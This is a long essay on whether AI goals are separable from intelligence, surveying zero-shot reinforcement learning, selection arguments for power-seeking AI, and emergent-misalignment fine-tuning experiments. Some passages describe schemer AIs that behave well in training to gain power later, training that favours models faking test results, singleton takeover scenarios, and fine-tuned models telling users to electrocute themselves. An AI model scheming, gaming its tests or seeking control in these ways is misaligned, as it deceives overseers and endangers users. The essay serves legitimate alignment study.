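The predictions in ψ assume that the robot follows a particular policy after its first action, and this policy may suit the old goal better than the new one. If the robot has predictions for several policies, it can choose the action with the highest value under any of them. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* proves that, with accurate predictions, this does at least as well as each of those policies, though it may fall short of the best possible behaviour. A later method learns a policy for each set of weights. *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (Touati, Rapin and Ollivier, 2022) shows that if the robot learns these policies perfectly, it behaves optimally for every goal that is a weighted sum of the features.

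Other goals can't be expressed as weights on dust and noise. For example, the owner might want the robot to clean except when a baby is asleep nearby. The designer would have to add a feature for this in advance.

A few well-chosen features can cover many goals, though. Touati and colleagues consider an agent that moves around a circle of n positions. Two features, the sine and cosine of the agent's angle on the circle, are enough to let it aim for any position. Using one feature per position would require a million features for a million positions. The computation needed to keep a goal replaceable therefore depends on how much structure the possible goals share.

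### Forward–backward representations

Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, introduced a method that learns its own features. It trains two functions, F and B, on records of what happened when an agent acted in its environment, with no rewards attached. A list of d numbers, z, stands for a goal. The method works as follows:

1. Train F and B so that F(s, a, z) · B(s′) predicts how much time the agent will spend in state s′ after taking action a in state s and then following the policy for z. The prediction is relative to how common s′ is in the records, and later visits count for less.
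2. When someone supplies a reward function r, average over the recorded states to get z = E[r(s)B(s)].
3. Calculate Q(s, a) = F(s, a, z) · z for each action and take the action with the highest Q.

The value of an action is the time the agent will spend in each state multiplied by the reward there, added up over all states. This equals the average of F(s, a, z) · B(s′) × r(s′) over the recorded states s′. F doesn't depend on s′, so it factors out of the average. The remaining average, of B(s′) × r(s′), is z, so the action's value is F(s, a, z) · z.

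The agent can then pursue goals that nobody specified during training. To make it reach a target while avoiding certain places, Touati and Ollivier take B of the target and subtract a multiple of B of each forbidden place. This worked in mazes, with a simulated robot arm, and in a version of the video game *Ms. Pacman*, although in one game a monster forced the agent to take a longer route.

Training still involves goals. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) classifies the method as only "pseudo reward-free", because F has to be trained on many values of z, each of which represents a task.

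### What a fixed number of dimensions loses

The method reduces every goal, however complicated, to d numbers, so some different goals get the same numbers. Touati and Ollivier point out that the agent treats any reward uncorrelated with B as zero. They expect a small d to preserve the broad layout of a reward and blur its details. In one maze, an agent with d = 25 often stopped right next to its goal.

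*Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) proves that an exact representation requires d to be at least the number of states times the number of actions. A world with 20 states and 5 actions therefore needs at least 100 dimensions. A robot arm that can bend to any angle has infinitely many states, so no finite d is enough. With fewer dimensions than required, the error in Q can be arbitrarily large for some rewards. For example, if B maps a reward to zero, the agent predicts a value of zero for every action, so making the reward a million times larger makes the error a million times larger.

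The rewards that researchers test are much easier than these worst cases. Touati and colleagues compared the forward–backward method with a standard algorithm trained separately for each task on the same data with the rewards attached. Across 13 tasks, with d at 50 or 100, the forward–backward method reached 81% of the standard algorithm's performance on average, and 85% on its best dataset. Both figures are below Yudkowsky's 95%, but his standard compares agents with different goals, while this experiment compares an agent that can change goals with agents trained for a single task.

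Zheng and colleagues point out that the method is also hard to train, because the policy for z depends on F, while F has to predict the results of that policy. Each therefore keeps changing as the other is trained. In a test world with three states and three actions, the method's predictions still had an error of about 0.04 after 100,000 training steps. Their simpler version, one-step FB, predicts only the results of the behaviour that produced the data, then uses those predictions once to choose better actions. Its error fell to 10⁻⁷ or less within 40,000 steps, though its target was easier to learn.

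They then compared both versions with five other methods in ten groups of simulated tasks. The following are four of the average scores, which are comparable only within a row:

| Tasks | Forward–backward | One-step FB | Best of the other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot | 246 | 645 | 546 |
| Cheetah-like robot | 271 | 378 | 187 |
| Two-legged walker | 400 | 379 | 619 |
| Moving a single cube | 2 | 3 | 30 |

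One-step FB beat the original in eight of the ten groups. The abstract gives an average improvement of 24%, but in the results section one-step FB did 1.4 times as well, which matches the average of the ten ratios. This is mildly encouraging for orthogonality, because F in one-step FB doesn't depend on the goal, and separating knowledge from goals more cleanly improved the results here. However, one-step FB can miss the best policy when finding it would take several rounds of improvement.

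The results on the cube tasks are less encouraging. The best method there, HILP, explicitly learns distances to goal states, and Zheng and colleagues suspect that this gives it an advantage when an agent earns a reward only for reaching a particular state. A method designed around a certain kind of goal can thus beat one designed for every kind. *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) argues more generally that designers who know how likely each task is should choose features to suit those tasks, and that there is no reason to expect forward–backward representations to be optimal.

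An agent with limited capacity that is built to accept any goal will serve some goals better than others. This refutes the idea that one practical agent could switch to any goal without performing worse. It is much weaker evidence against the strong form, because a designer could train a different agent for a goal the first one serves poorly.

### Knowledge that many goals require

These algorithms build in some separation between knowledge and goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent can pursue many goals, its behaviour contains enough information to reconstruct an approximate model of its environment, however engineers built or trained the agent.

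Their agent receives a goal and chooses actions based on the goal and what has happened so far. A goal can be a sequence of up to n subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. The agent must be competent, which means that for each goal its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Let P be the true probability that an action in one state leads to a particular next state. Someone who can observe what the agent does for different goals can then estimate P with an error of at most

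√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The method is to give the agent either-or goals and see which option it pursues. For example, one could have a robot try a door many times, with the goal of correctly predicting beforehand whether the door will open more than 30 times. A competent robot will pick the more likely answer. Repeating this with other numbers narrows down the probability that the door opens.

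If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 with sequences of up to 51 subgoals, and at most about 0.05 with up to 201. The guarantee is less useful for rare events. If P is 0.01 instead, the bound for 51 subgoals is about 0.02, twice the probability itself, so a competent agent may know almost nothing about unlikely events.

The theorem requires an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The probability of each next state must depend only on the current state and action, and must not change over time. The agent must see the whole state, choose its actions without randomness, and handle sequences of more than one subgoal. Richens and colleagues prove that nothing about P can be learned from the behaviour of an agent that is optimal only for immediate results. *General Agents Contain World Models,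 even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) claims the result for agents that may not see the whole state and whose choices may be random.

Richens and colleagues also ran an experiment in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no useful guarantee. The researchers still recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer sequences of subgoals.

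The theorem supports one part of the view behind the strong form. The probabilities it recovers describe the environment and are the same whatever the agent's goals, so two agents that are highly competent across these goals must share much of their knowledge. But the theorem doesn't show that an agent plans with this knowledge or that it stores it separately, since the information could be spread through the same parameters as everything else.

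### Agents that learn only what they need

The theorem covers agents that are competent at many goals, and an agent with a single goal may learn much less. Any agent inside the world is smaller than the world, so its model has to leave things out, and its goal affects what it can omit. The researcher who distinguished design from runtime gives the example of networks trained only to earn a particular reward, which learn whatever helps to predict that reward. Nobody can later recover the information they ignored. Just changing the goal of a robot that has learned only to keep floors clean won't make it a good museum guard, because it never learned which objects are valuable.

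A critic of the orthogonality thesis concludes from such cases that beliefs and goals develop together. In the critic's example, a worm with 302 neurons can avoid heat but can't want a job, because it has no concept of one. More intelligent agents can represent more goals, but some concepts would still be too large for any agent simpler than its environment. One reader replies that the strong form already allows for this, because the difficulty of representing a concept is part of the difficulty of the goal. This reply answers the worm example, and it also answers the museum robot example if an agent built to guard museums from the start would have been equally efficient.

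How much an agent can leave out depends on how narrow its goal is. Filling the world with paperclips could require geology, law, chemistry and dealing with people who object. Nobody could list every subgoal in advance, so the agent would need a component that accepts new subgoals and works out how to achieve them. An agent whose goal is to cure every disease would need one too. Both would have to spend computation on keeping subgoals replaceable, even if their final goals were fixed, and a component that can plan a mine for one agent could plan a mine for the other. This is a good reason to expect only small differences in efficiency between ambitious goals, although nobody has measured those differences in a system that capable.

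The argument doesn't apply to narrow goals, which a specialist system can pursue without most of this machinery. It also doesn't imply that current systems can accept every ambitious goal equally well. One commenter suggests a more limited kind of orthogonality, in which models trained on large amounts of human data are good at pursuing any goal a person might plausibly have, and guesses that some of this flexibility would survive further training on results. Another expects each system to be easiest to direct towards goals close to its training, such as banter for a chatbot or seeking power for an AI trained on long strategic games.

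## Goals favoured by competition and selection

Even if engineers could build an equally capable agent for any ambitious goal, competition between those agents might leave only some of the goals in existence. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* argues from this possibility. Its author accepts that intelligence doesn't imply human morality and that a brilliant paperclip maximizer is possible, but disputes that a machine which keeps improving itself will stay devoted to a narrow goal it happened to acquire in training.

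### The argument from selection

According to the essay, some goals naturally lead an agent to become more intelligent, keep its options open and learn more about the world. If many AIs with different goals compete for energy, computers and influence, and can modify themselves, those with such goals should tend to outlast the others. The essay argues that if this process has an end point, it is intelligence improving itself rather than human morality or paperclips.

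A paperclip maximizer has extra work to do in such a contest. It has to keep the concept of a paperclip meaningful whenever its understanding of physics changes, reject changes to its motives that would make it more adaptable, and defend itself against rivals that aim directly at general capability. *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis* makes a similar argument, in which an AI that doesn't spend effort making useless paperclips gets better at existing and eventually displaces the rest. It compares giving an AI a goal to balancing a pencil on its point, because the pencil may stay up for a long time but won't stand up again by itself once a puff of wind knocks it over.

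The essay also uses humans as evidence. Our ancestors wanted status and were curious about the next valley, and people with the same drives went on to map the cosmic microwave background. A sceptic could call this the old pursuit of status in a modern setting, and the author agrees but takes it as support, because the drive didn't stay tied to its original objects. But human goals have broadened in many directions. The essay's own examples include monasteries and birth control, which don't help people leave more descendants. This fits Taylor's view, that values change without converging, better than the idea of a single end point.

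### Nick Land's version

The essay takes its end point from Land. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had argued that almost any advanced AI would try to preserve itself, acquire resources and become more efficient. Most people in this debate treat these drives as means to an AI's other goals. Land thinks they are the only final goals that matter, because nature has only ever produced final goals by exaggerating instrumental ones. He considers improving intelligence the greatest of these drives, and expects an AI that follows it to outcompete any AI tied to an outside goal.

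Land also rewrites the story of Gandhi and the murder pill. In his version, the pill would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent but might change his values in ways he can't foresee, since only someone who had already taken it could think the changes through. Land calls the desire to take it the "will to think", and argues that refusing it means trusting something other than intelligence to decide what to do.

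This challenge to stable goals is stronger than it may seem. Suppose a paperclip maximizer expects such a pill to have a 50% chance of multiplying its output by ten and a 50% chance of changing its goal, which would end paperclip production. Taking the pill multiplies the expected number of paperclips by five, so the agent takes it. If it takes ten such pills, its goal has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving. An agent could therefore lose its goal through the risks it takes to pursue it. It would avoid this if it could improve in small steps and restore an earlier copy of itself whenever its goal changed. The argument also doesn't establish which goal would replace paperclips.

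One writer who shares Land's expectations, but dreads the outcome that he welcomes, sets out five positions. The last column adds some of the people who hold or discuss them:

| Position | Claim | Associated with |
|---|---|---|
| Strong orthogonality | It is equally easy to design an agent for any goal, apart from the difficulty of the goal itself | Yudkowsky |
| Orthogonality | Arbitrarily intelligent agents can exist with any kind of goal | Bostrom and Armstrong, with exceptions |
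| Obliqueness | Agents don't tend to divide neatly into values that stay fixed and beliefs that converge | Taylor |
| Diagonality | All sufficiently advanced systems end up maximizing intelligence or power and lose their other values | Land |
| Universalist moral internalism | All sufficiently advanced systems discover objective morality and act on it | The critics Häggström answers |

Diagonality here also specifies the goals that agents end up with, which Taylor's definition left open. The selection essay is closest to this position, though its claim is about the agents that survive competition.

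The five positions answer different questions, so they don't form a single scale. Both versions of orthogonality concern which agents could exist, while diagonality concerns what happens to agents over time. Someone could therefore believe that a paperclip maximizer is as easy to build as any other agent and also that it would lose out in a world with many competing agents. The writer who listed them also holds a mixed view, that the pursuit of power is probably the strongest attractor but a superintelligence could resist it by checking itself for changes in its values and reloading an uncorrupted version.

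### Building an agent and winning a contest

Several readers of the selection essay thought it did not address the strong form. One said that the strong form is about designing a mind from scratch with a deep understanding of intelligence, in a universe without competitors if necessary, and is not a prediction about minds that people grow or that emerge from competition. This reader called it "trivially false" that every goal would be equally likely to emerge from competition. The essay's author rejected the restriction to a universe without competitors.

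Yudkowsky's test of the strong form compares an agent that wants paperclips with a superintelligence hired to make them. If the first agent loses to a third party only because it spends its resources on paperclips, a hired superintelligence that spent as much would lose too, so the loss would not refute the strong form. The selection argument refutes the strong form only if wanting paperclips makes an agent worse at planning than being paid to make them. The argument could still matter to forecasters even if it doesn't refute the strong form.

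But a second reply challenges the forecast as well, on the grounds that an agent with almost any long-term goal can pursue power as a means to it. A paperclip maximizer could spend billions of years improving its mind and gathering resources, and make its first paperclip only when it had nothing more to gain by waiting. Until then it would act much like an agent that wanted power for its own sake. The essay addresses this reply in advance, arguing that agents also need motives that hold up under reflection, new theories and unexpected events.

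The essay calls it contradictory to imagine an AI that is reflective enough to conquer the world but never notices that its goal is an accident of training. One commenter answers that the AI would notice and not care. People know that evolution gave them many of their values by accident, and they still hold them.

### The cost that would have to remain

The selection argument withstands these replies only if a paperclip maximizer bears some burden that a pure power-seeker avoids, and cannot postpone it until the competition is over. Making paperclips doesn't meet this condition, because the maximizer can do it afterwards. Storing the goal takes very little memory, since even 10,000 bits are trivial for a large system.

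Having to translate its goal into new ontologies is less clearly a disadvantage for a paperclip maximizer than the essay suggests. According to the essay, a power-seeker deals more directly with "what is actually there", but fundamental physics doesn't include power or intelligence any more than it includes paperclips, so a power-seeker would have to translate its goal too. It would also have to choose what kind of intelligence to develop, and as another commenter points out, there are endlessly many kinds, just as there are endlessly many branches of mathematics.

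A more plausible disadvantage comes from self-modification. An agent that wanted only more intelligence in the world, whoever had it, could accept any change that made it or its successors more capable. A paperclip maximizer would have to check whether each change preserved its goal, and would reject some that would make it more capable. But an agent that wanted power *for itself* would have the same problem, because a successor might turn against it, so the advantage belongs to agents that don't mind what replaces them.

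Valuing power for its own sake can also be a disadvantage. A strong chess program looks for moves that lead to a win, and it will sacrifice its queen to get one because it has no separate goal of keeping the queen. An agent that treated intelligence as a final goal might keep putting resources into intelligence when weapons or fuel would do more to keep it alive.

The size of the remaining cost matters too. Suppose two agents each start with a kilogram of machinery and repeatedly double it, but one grows slightly more slowly. The observable universe contains very roughly 10^53 kilograms of ordinary matter, so even an agent that could reach all of it would double only about 176 times. If the slower agent manages a fraction c fewer doublings in the same time, it ends up smaller by a factor of 2^(176c), ignoring any fighting between them:

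| Slower growth | The faster agent's final size, relative to the slower one's |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 200,000 times |
| 1% | 3.4 times |
| 0.1% | 1.13 times |

A lasting disadvantage of 10% would nearly eliminate paperclip maximizers, but one of 0.1% would hardly affect them. A small disadvantage would be decisive only if agents kept taking territory from each other after growth had stopped. That depends on whether defenders can hold their territory, which nobody knows.

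Some goals can't be postponed. An agent that cares about the people alive today, for example, can't use the Earth as raw material for a thousand years and then restore them, so it has to protect them while competing with agents that have no such commitment. Selection may therefore favour goals that can be postponed much more strongly than it disfavours combining intelligence with a goal like making paperclips, which would be bad for human values.

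### Early winners and simple ones

Competition might also end before it has selected much. A singleton is a single decision-maker with effective control over its whole world. If an AI with a simple goal became one quickly, it could suppress all its rivals and keep the goal. The essay calls this the real crux, and answers that even a singleton benefits from intelligence, because it has to repair itself, control its descendants and prepare for threats it can't fully predict.

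One reader suggested that staying in control might not be so hard, since the largest organizations on Earth control a growing share of its resources. The author replied that Rome and the British Empire dominated their worlds and still broke up. The comparison is weak, because no emperor could copy himself or read his successors' minds. Even if ruling the universe takes great intelligence, the ruler might value that intelligence merely as a means. A commenter on a draft of the essay thinks a singleton with a stable goal may be possible for narrow, simple goals but not for every goal, because an ambitious goal may contain unnoticed contradictions.

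Another commenter thinks that selection could favour *less* intelligence. Thinking takes energy, so competition penalizes any thinking that uses more energy than it helps to gain. If technology eventually reached its limits, the winners might be "locusts", self-copying space probes with just enough intelligence to spread and consume any energy they found. Others replied that intelligence also helps to gain energy, as the human takeover of the Earth shows, and that a clever military strategy could defeat a larger number of simple probes. Human history shows that extra intelligence has been an advantage so far, but not that further increases will always be one, as Land's view seems to require.

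### Selection inside an agent

An agent without rivals may still contain parts that compete with each other. Taylor, in *The Obliqueness Thesis*, uses this as evidence against a simple division of an agent into beliefs and values. If the belief part searches through a huge number of programs for ones that predict well, it might find a program that makes plans and has its own goal. Such programs are called optimization daemons, and they may take over the system that contains them.

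The market in logical induction shows how this could happen. A trader that has become rich by betting accurately can move prices, and the agent uses those prices to decide what to do. If the trader also had a goal in the outside world, it could give up some of its money to move a price in the direction that served that goal. The original utility function would remain in the program but would no longer fully determine what the agent did.

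One commenter sympathetic to Land describes a similar danger in a mind in which one component scores possible futures by a simple rule. If the other components became more intelligent while this one stayed the same, they could develop drives of their own and learn to work around it. The commenter compares this to the human brain, where evolution produced something like a reward system that people don't always obey.

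In his discussion of Arbital's entry, Christiano raises a related worry that some of an agent's internal processes might become optimized for their own spread. For example, a habit of thought could multiply because it was easy for other parts of the agent to copy, whether or not it was useful. If efficient thinking depended on such processes, the agent's official goal might control only part of its behaviour.

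A capable designer could guard against all this by limiting the search to programs too small to make plans, or by comparing predictions from several independent sources. A paperclip maximizer that understood the danger would have reason to do the same, because a daemon would leave it with fewer paperclips. These safeguards would use computing power, but that matters for the strong form only if they need more of it for some goals than for others. Checking whether a prediction came true takes the same amount of computing whatever the agent's goal. Checking whether a process serves the final goal might take more when the goal is complicated, though nobody has measured the difference.

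Daemons are a more serious problem for anyone who wants to predict an agent's behaviour from its design. A designer might install one goal and get an agent that pursues another. The new goal needn't be intelligence or power, since a daemon can have any goal that doesn't stop it from doing well in the search.

### What training selects

Developers also select between motivations when they train an AI. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, describes this in its behavioural selection model. Training can't reward a motivation directly, because it acts on behaviour:

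1. The AI attempts a task, and its motivations influence what it does.
2. The training process scores the result.
3. The process adjusts the AI so that whatever produced high-scoring behaviour has more influence next time.

A motivation gains influence if it leads to behaviour that gets it selected. In this sense it is fit, like a gene that helps an animal reproduce. But very different motivations can lead to the same behaviour.

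Suppose an AI that writes software might want to write working code, to get a high score, to gain power after training, or to finish quickly. If the tests catch every fault, the first three motives all lead it to write working code. An AI with the third motive is what Carlsmith calls a schemer, and it behaves well for now.

In a toy version of the model, each of four motivations starts with a quarter of the influence over the AI's behaviour. After each round, each motivation's share is multiplied by its score, and the shares are rescaled to add up to 100%. If the wish to finish quickly scores 0.5 and the others score 1, then after ten rounds it has about 0.03% of the influence and each of the others has about a third. More rounds would not change the balance between those three.

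When different motivations would earn the same score in training, other factors must determine which one prevails. One motivation may have more influence from the start, perhaps because it is simpler or because the AI learned something similar from human writing. Flawed tests can also make a difference. If a program could pass by detecting the tests and faking the results, training would favour the desire for a high score over the desire to write working code. It might also favour the desire for later power, unless the effort of plotting lowered the AI's score, as Carlsmith suggests it might.

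Selection by developers thus differs from the open-ended competition that Land imagines. It favours whatever earns a good score, so training reinforces a desire for power only if that desire produces behaviour that developers reward. Developers can tell the three surviving motivations apart only by putting the AI in situations where they would lead to different behaviour, or by finding evidence of them inside the network.

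## Experiments on changing the goals of trained models

Researchers have changed what language models learn, then tested the models in new situations or examined their internal activity. If a model had a separate goal, like U in the expected-utility formula, a little training should be enough to replace it. The model should remain as good at mathematics, programming and following instructions, and only the behaviour that depended on the old goal should change. A test of separability therefore has to measure how much training the change takes, what else changes with it, and whether the model loses capability.

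A new final goal would change an agent's behaviour almost everywhere, so a change with widespread side effects doesn't show that goals and intelligence are entangled. Several behaviours may just have a common cause inside the model. If the strong form is true, the same amount of training towards two equally tractable goals should produce about equally capable models.

These models may also have no final goals in the sense the thesis uses. A chatbot that gives dangerous advice might have the goal of causing harm, or it might be imitating a careless adviser, and researchers can rarely tell which from its answers. The experiments measure goal-like behaviour, so they are evidence about the thesis only to the extent that real goals would respond to training in the same way.

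### Bad code and bad advice

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training the finished model further on a small set of 6,000 examples of code with security holes. The model began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) lists examples in which the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick cash, and called for the eradication of humans. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

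The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions, but only 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. An answer usually counts as misaligned if another language model scores it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excludes gibberish.

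Betley and colleagues also ran two controls. Training on secure code didn't have this effect, and the effect largely disappeared when the training examples presented nearly identical insecure code as material for a security course. The model therefore seems to have learned something from the apparent intention behind the code.

Someone who believes in separable goals can say that the training changed one general thing, perhaps the kind of character the model plays, and that this led to the harmful answers, while on the entanglement view, training one habit produced many others that the researchers hadn't intended. One could decide between these readings by checking whether the new behaviours always appear together. If a single goal or character caused them all, models with the same overall rate of misalignment should misbehave in similar ways.

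Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They compared 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on Betley's eight questions. In 68% of the pairs, at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.2 on a scale where 1 is the largest possible shift. This result is consistent with fine-tuning causing several partly independent changes, or producing several different bad characters, but not with a single switch from good to bad.

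### Why models don't learn the narrow lesson

A model trained on bad medical advice could learn to give bad advice only about medicine, or it could learn to behave badly in general. Turner, Soligo and colleagues compared these two changes. According to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), they found that the general change is much easier to achieve, as measured by efficiency and stability. A change is efficient if it fits the training data well for its parameter norm, the overall size of the change to the model's parameters. It is stable if it still fits the data after small disturbances to those parameters.

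A toy calculation shows why efficiency matters. Let g be the size of the general change and n the size of the narrow one, and suppose the model fits its training data perfectly when

3g + n = 10

Training starts with g and n at zero and repeatedly steps in the direction that improves the fit fastest. Since g has three times as much effect as n, it moves three times as far, and training stops at g = 3 and n = 1. The norm of this change is √(3² + 1²), or about 3.2. A purely narrow change would need n = 10, so its norm would be 10. Both changes fit the data equally well, but ordinary training produces the mostly general one.

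Zhang and colleagues tested whether changing the size of the training steps over time could lead to a narrow solution. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, on risky financial advice, using a different schedule of step sizes in each run. They found no run that fitted the training data as well as the others but behaved much better on unrelated questions, as a narrow solution would. In most of their experiments, a better fit to the bad advice went with more misalignment elsewhere.

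This result bears on whether shared concepts make some goals easier to learn. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes persona directions, patterns of activity that correspond to characters, as giving access to broad sets of behaviours the model already has. It also reports that adjusting these directions during training improves the fit faster than learning a narrow behaviour does. On this account, the general change is easier to learn because the model already has a concept of a reckless or malicious speaker and only has to use it.

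But the general lesson may be shorter to state. "Give bad advice" takes fewer words than "give bad advice about medicine and good advice about everything else", even for someone who shares no concepts with the model. The general goal itself would then be simpler, and the result would not be evidence against the equality reading. One could test this by training models from scratch on text in which many people are careless about one subject and careful about the rest. If the narrow change then became easy, the reason would be the concepts the model already had.

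Ease of training is also a poor measure of description length. A model can easily learn a thousand random ten-digit phone numbers, although describing them takes about 33,000 bits. A program for a cryptographic hash is short, but training may never produce it. The comparison of norms helps forecasters by showing which changes training favours in these models, but it doesn't measure K(goals).

### Persona directions

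Researchers can also change behaviour without retraining a model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains how to find a persona vector, a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to a character trait:

v = (average activity with the trait) − (average activity without it)

To steer the model, one adds a multiple of this vector to its activity h while it writes:

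h′ = h + αv

A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative one suppresses it.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI looked for such directions using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They compared models before and after fine-tuning and found several "misaligned persona" features. One of them, a toxic persona feature, controlled emergent misalignment most strongly and could be used to predict whether a model would show it. Emergent misalignment also appeared in models that had never had safety training, so it isn't only a result of forgetting that training. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour.

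Later work at OpenAI suggests that this may not be a single dial for a model's character. *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes features that become weaker in misaligned models. Strengthening some of them can restore good behaviour. But many of the features that do this best have only a limited ability to make the original model misbehave when researchers weaken them, whereas a single dial should work in both directions.

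Nadaf's experiment tests more directly whether a character exists before the fine-tuning that seems to create it. Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read the same answer twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the same speaker as carefully cautious. Because the answer was identical, the difference in the model's activity reflected the description of the speaker. Nadaf did this in four unrelated domains, and the directions of these differences overlapped by 0.513 on average, where 1 means complete overlap. Random sets of directions would overlap by about 0.0008.

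Nadaf then intervened on these shared directions in several ways:

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Remove them from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning | Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0% |
| Remove an equal number of random directions instead | No change |
| Add them to the original model, without fine-tuning | Misaligned answers rose with the dose, up to 45.4% |
| Remove them from the updates to the model's parameters | No effect |

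The first and third results favour a separable character. Removing it didn't make the model incoherent, since its coherence score rose from 85.9 to 96.3. The character also takes little space to specify. Nadaf intervened at three layers, each with activity 5,120 numbers wide. If one direction per layer is enough, the whole intervention takes 15,360 numbers, or about 246,000 bits at 16 bits each. In the notation of the earlier sections,

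K(steered model | original model) ≤ 246,000 + c

That is about a millionth of the 224 billion bits in the model's 14 billion parameters. It is an upper bound on the number of bits needed to change this model's character, and it is low because the model already contains information about reckless people.

Other results from the same experiment support entanglement. Removing the directions during training also eliminated the narrow behaviour that the training data taught, so Nadaf didn't get a model that gave bad advice on only one subject. The interventions that worked measurably reduced the model's capability. Although the character is easy to find in the model's activity, editing the parameters after training failed to remove it in every version Nadaf tried. After the sharpest edit, steering still produced misalignment at the same dose as before, and about 97% of the deleted pattern had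 formed again.

To separate these readings, researchers would have to steer a model between several characters and test its mathematics, programming and planning at each setting. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), which covers four open models, takes a step toward this. It uses the steering strength that produces the most misalignment while keeping incoherent answers to 10% or less. But a model can write coherently and still be worse at solving problems than before.

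### Replications and newer models

Several groups have reproduced emergent misalignment. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models fine-tuned on bad medical, financial and sports advice gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time on 168 questions outside those subjects. Zhang and colleagues found the effect in models fine-tuned on answers people wrote on a chemistry forum. The most downvoted answers led to more misalignment than the most upvoted ones, but even the upvoted answers produced some.

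That last detail suggests that part of the effect comes from fine-tuning in general. Nadaf's attempt to repeat Betley's control also raises this possibility. The 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time after training on insecure code and 4.5–8.0% of the time after training on the educational version, whereas Betley had found more misalignment after insecure code. Nadaf did find the expected difference in the first step of training, but it was small.

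Good behaviour may not return as easily as Wang and colleagues' result suggests. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model alternately on risky financial advice and safe advice. At first, 40 safe examples seemed enough to realign the model, which was then hard to misalign again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the rapid realignment disappeared, and they could misalign the model again. Because the change depended on the length of the answers, it looks more like a habit of style than a new goal.

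Domingues and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on newer models, and they measured capability separately. They report each change in behaviour as a share of the room it had to get worse:

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

Here r is the rate of bad behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ the rate afterwards. A rise from 10% to 55%, for example, gives Δ = 0.5. These are the averages over 13 datasets for five of the eight models:

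| Model | Δ over all behaviours | Δ for deception | Capability | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | −6.7 points | −23.0 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | −1.7 points | −11.1 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | +0.6 points | −12.9 points |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | +0.3 points | −0.9 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | +0.2 points | −0.1 points |

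Capability is measured as an average of tests of science knowledge, school mathematics and instruction-following. The Gemma-4-31B result is the best evidence for separability, because deception rose sharply while most other behaviours, capability and coherence hardly changed. However, deception was already common before fine-tuning, at 46–70% across the models, which makes the result less dramatic. In Ministral-3-14B, behaviour and capability got worse together, and Domingues and colleagues warn that some of its apparent misalignment may be a loss of capability.

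Qwen3.8-27B barely changed. Its character may be unusually stable, or the fine-tuning may have adjusted too little of the model. The method adjusted the attention parts of only 16 of the model's 64 layers, because the other layers use a different design that it did not adjust. Training all of the model's parameters would show which explanation is right.

Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run, and language models scored the answers. Domingues and colleagues cite work by Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, showing that misalignment rates change substantially when different judges score the same answers. Small differences between models in the table therefore mean little, but the gap between 0.565 and 0.001 is too large to dismiss for these reasons.

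### Do models' preferences become more alike?

Fine-tuning experiments show what happens when someone changes a model. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked what models prefer already, and whether their preferences change with scale. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and had 23 language models choose between pairs of them. They asked each question in both orders, then looked for utilities that would explain the choices. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the model prefers x to y with probability

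P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

If this formula predicts choices that the researchers held back, the model's preferences are roughly consistent.

Larger models were more consistent. Choosing at random between each pair of three outcomes would produce circular preferences a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns are circular. In the largest models, the rate was below 1%. These models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible results. When they answered open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, they named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

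Mazeika and colleagues take this as evidence that language models have real value systems. The finding also fits Taylor's claim that coherent preferences go with intelligence. But larger models may just be better at answering questions consistently. A small model that always picks option A will seem indifferent between every pair, because asking in both orders makes its choices cancel out. Asking the same models which of two objects is heavier would be a useful control. If circular answers about weight became rarer with scale at the same rate as circular preferences, the result would reflect general consistency rather than values.

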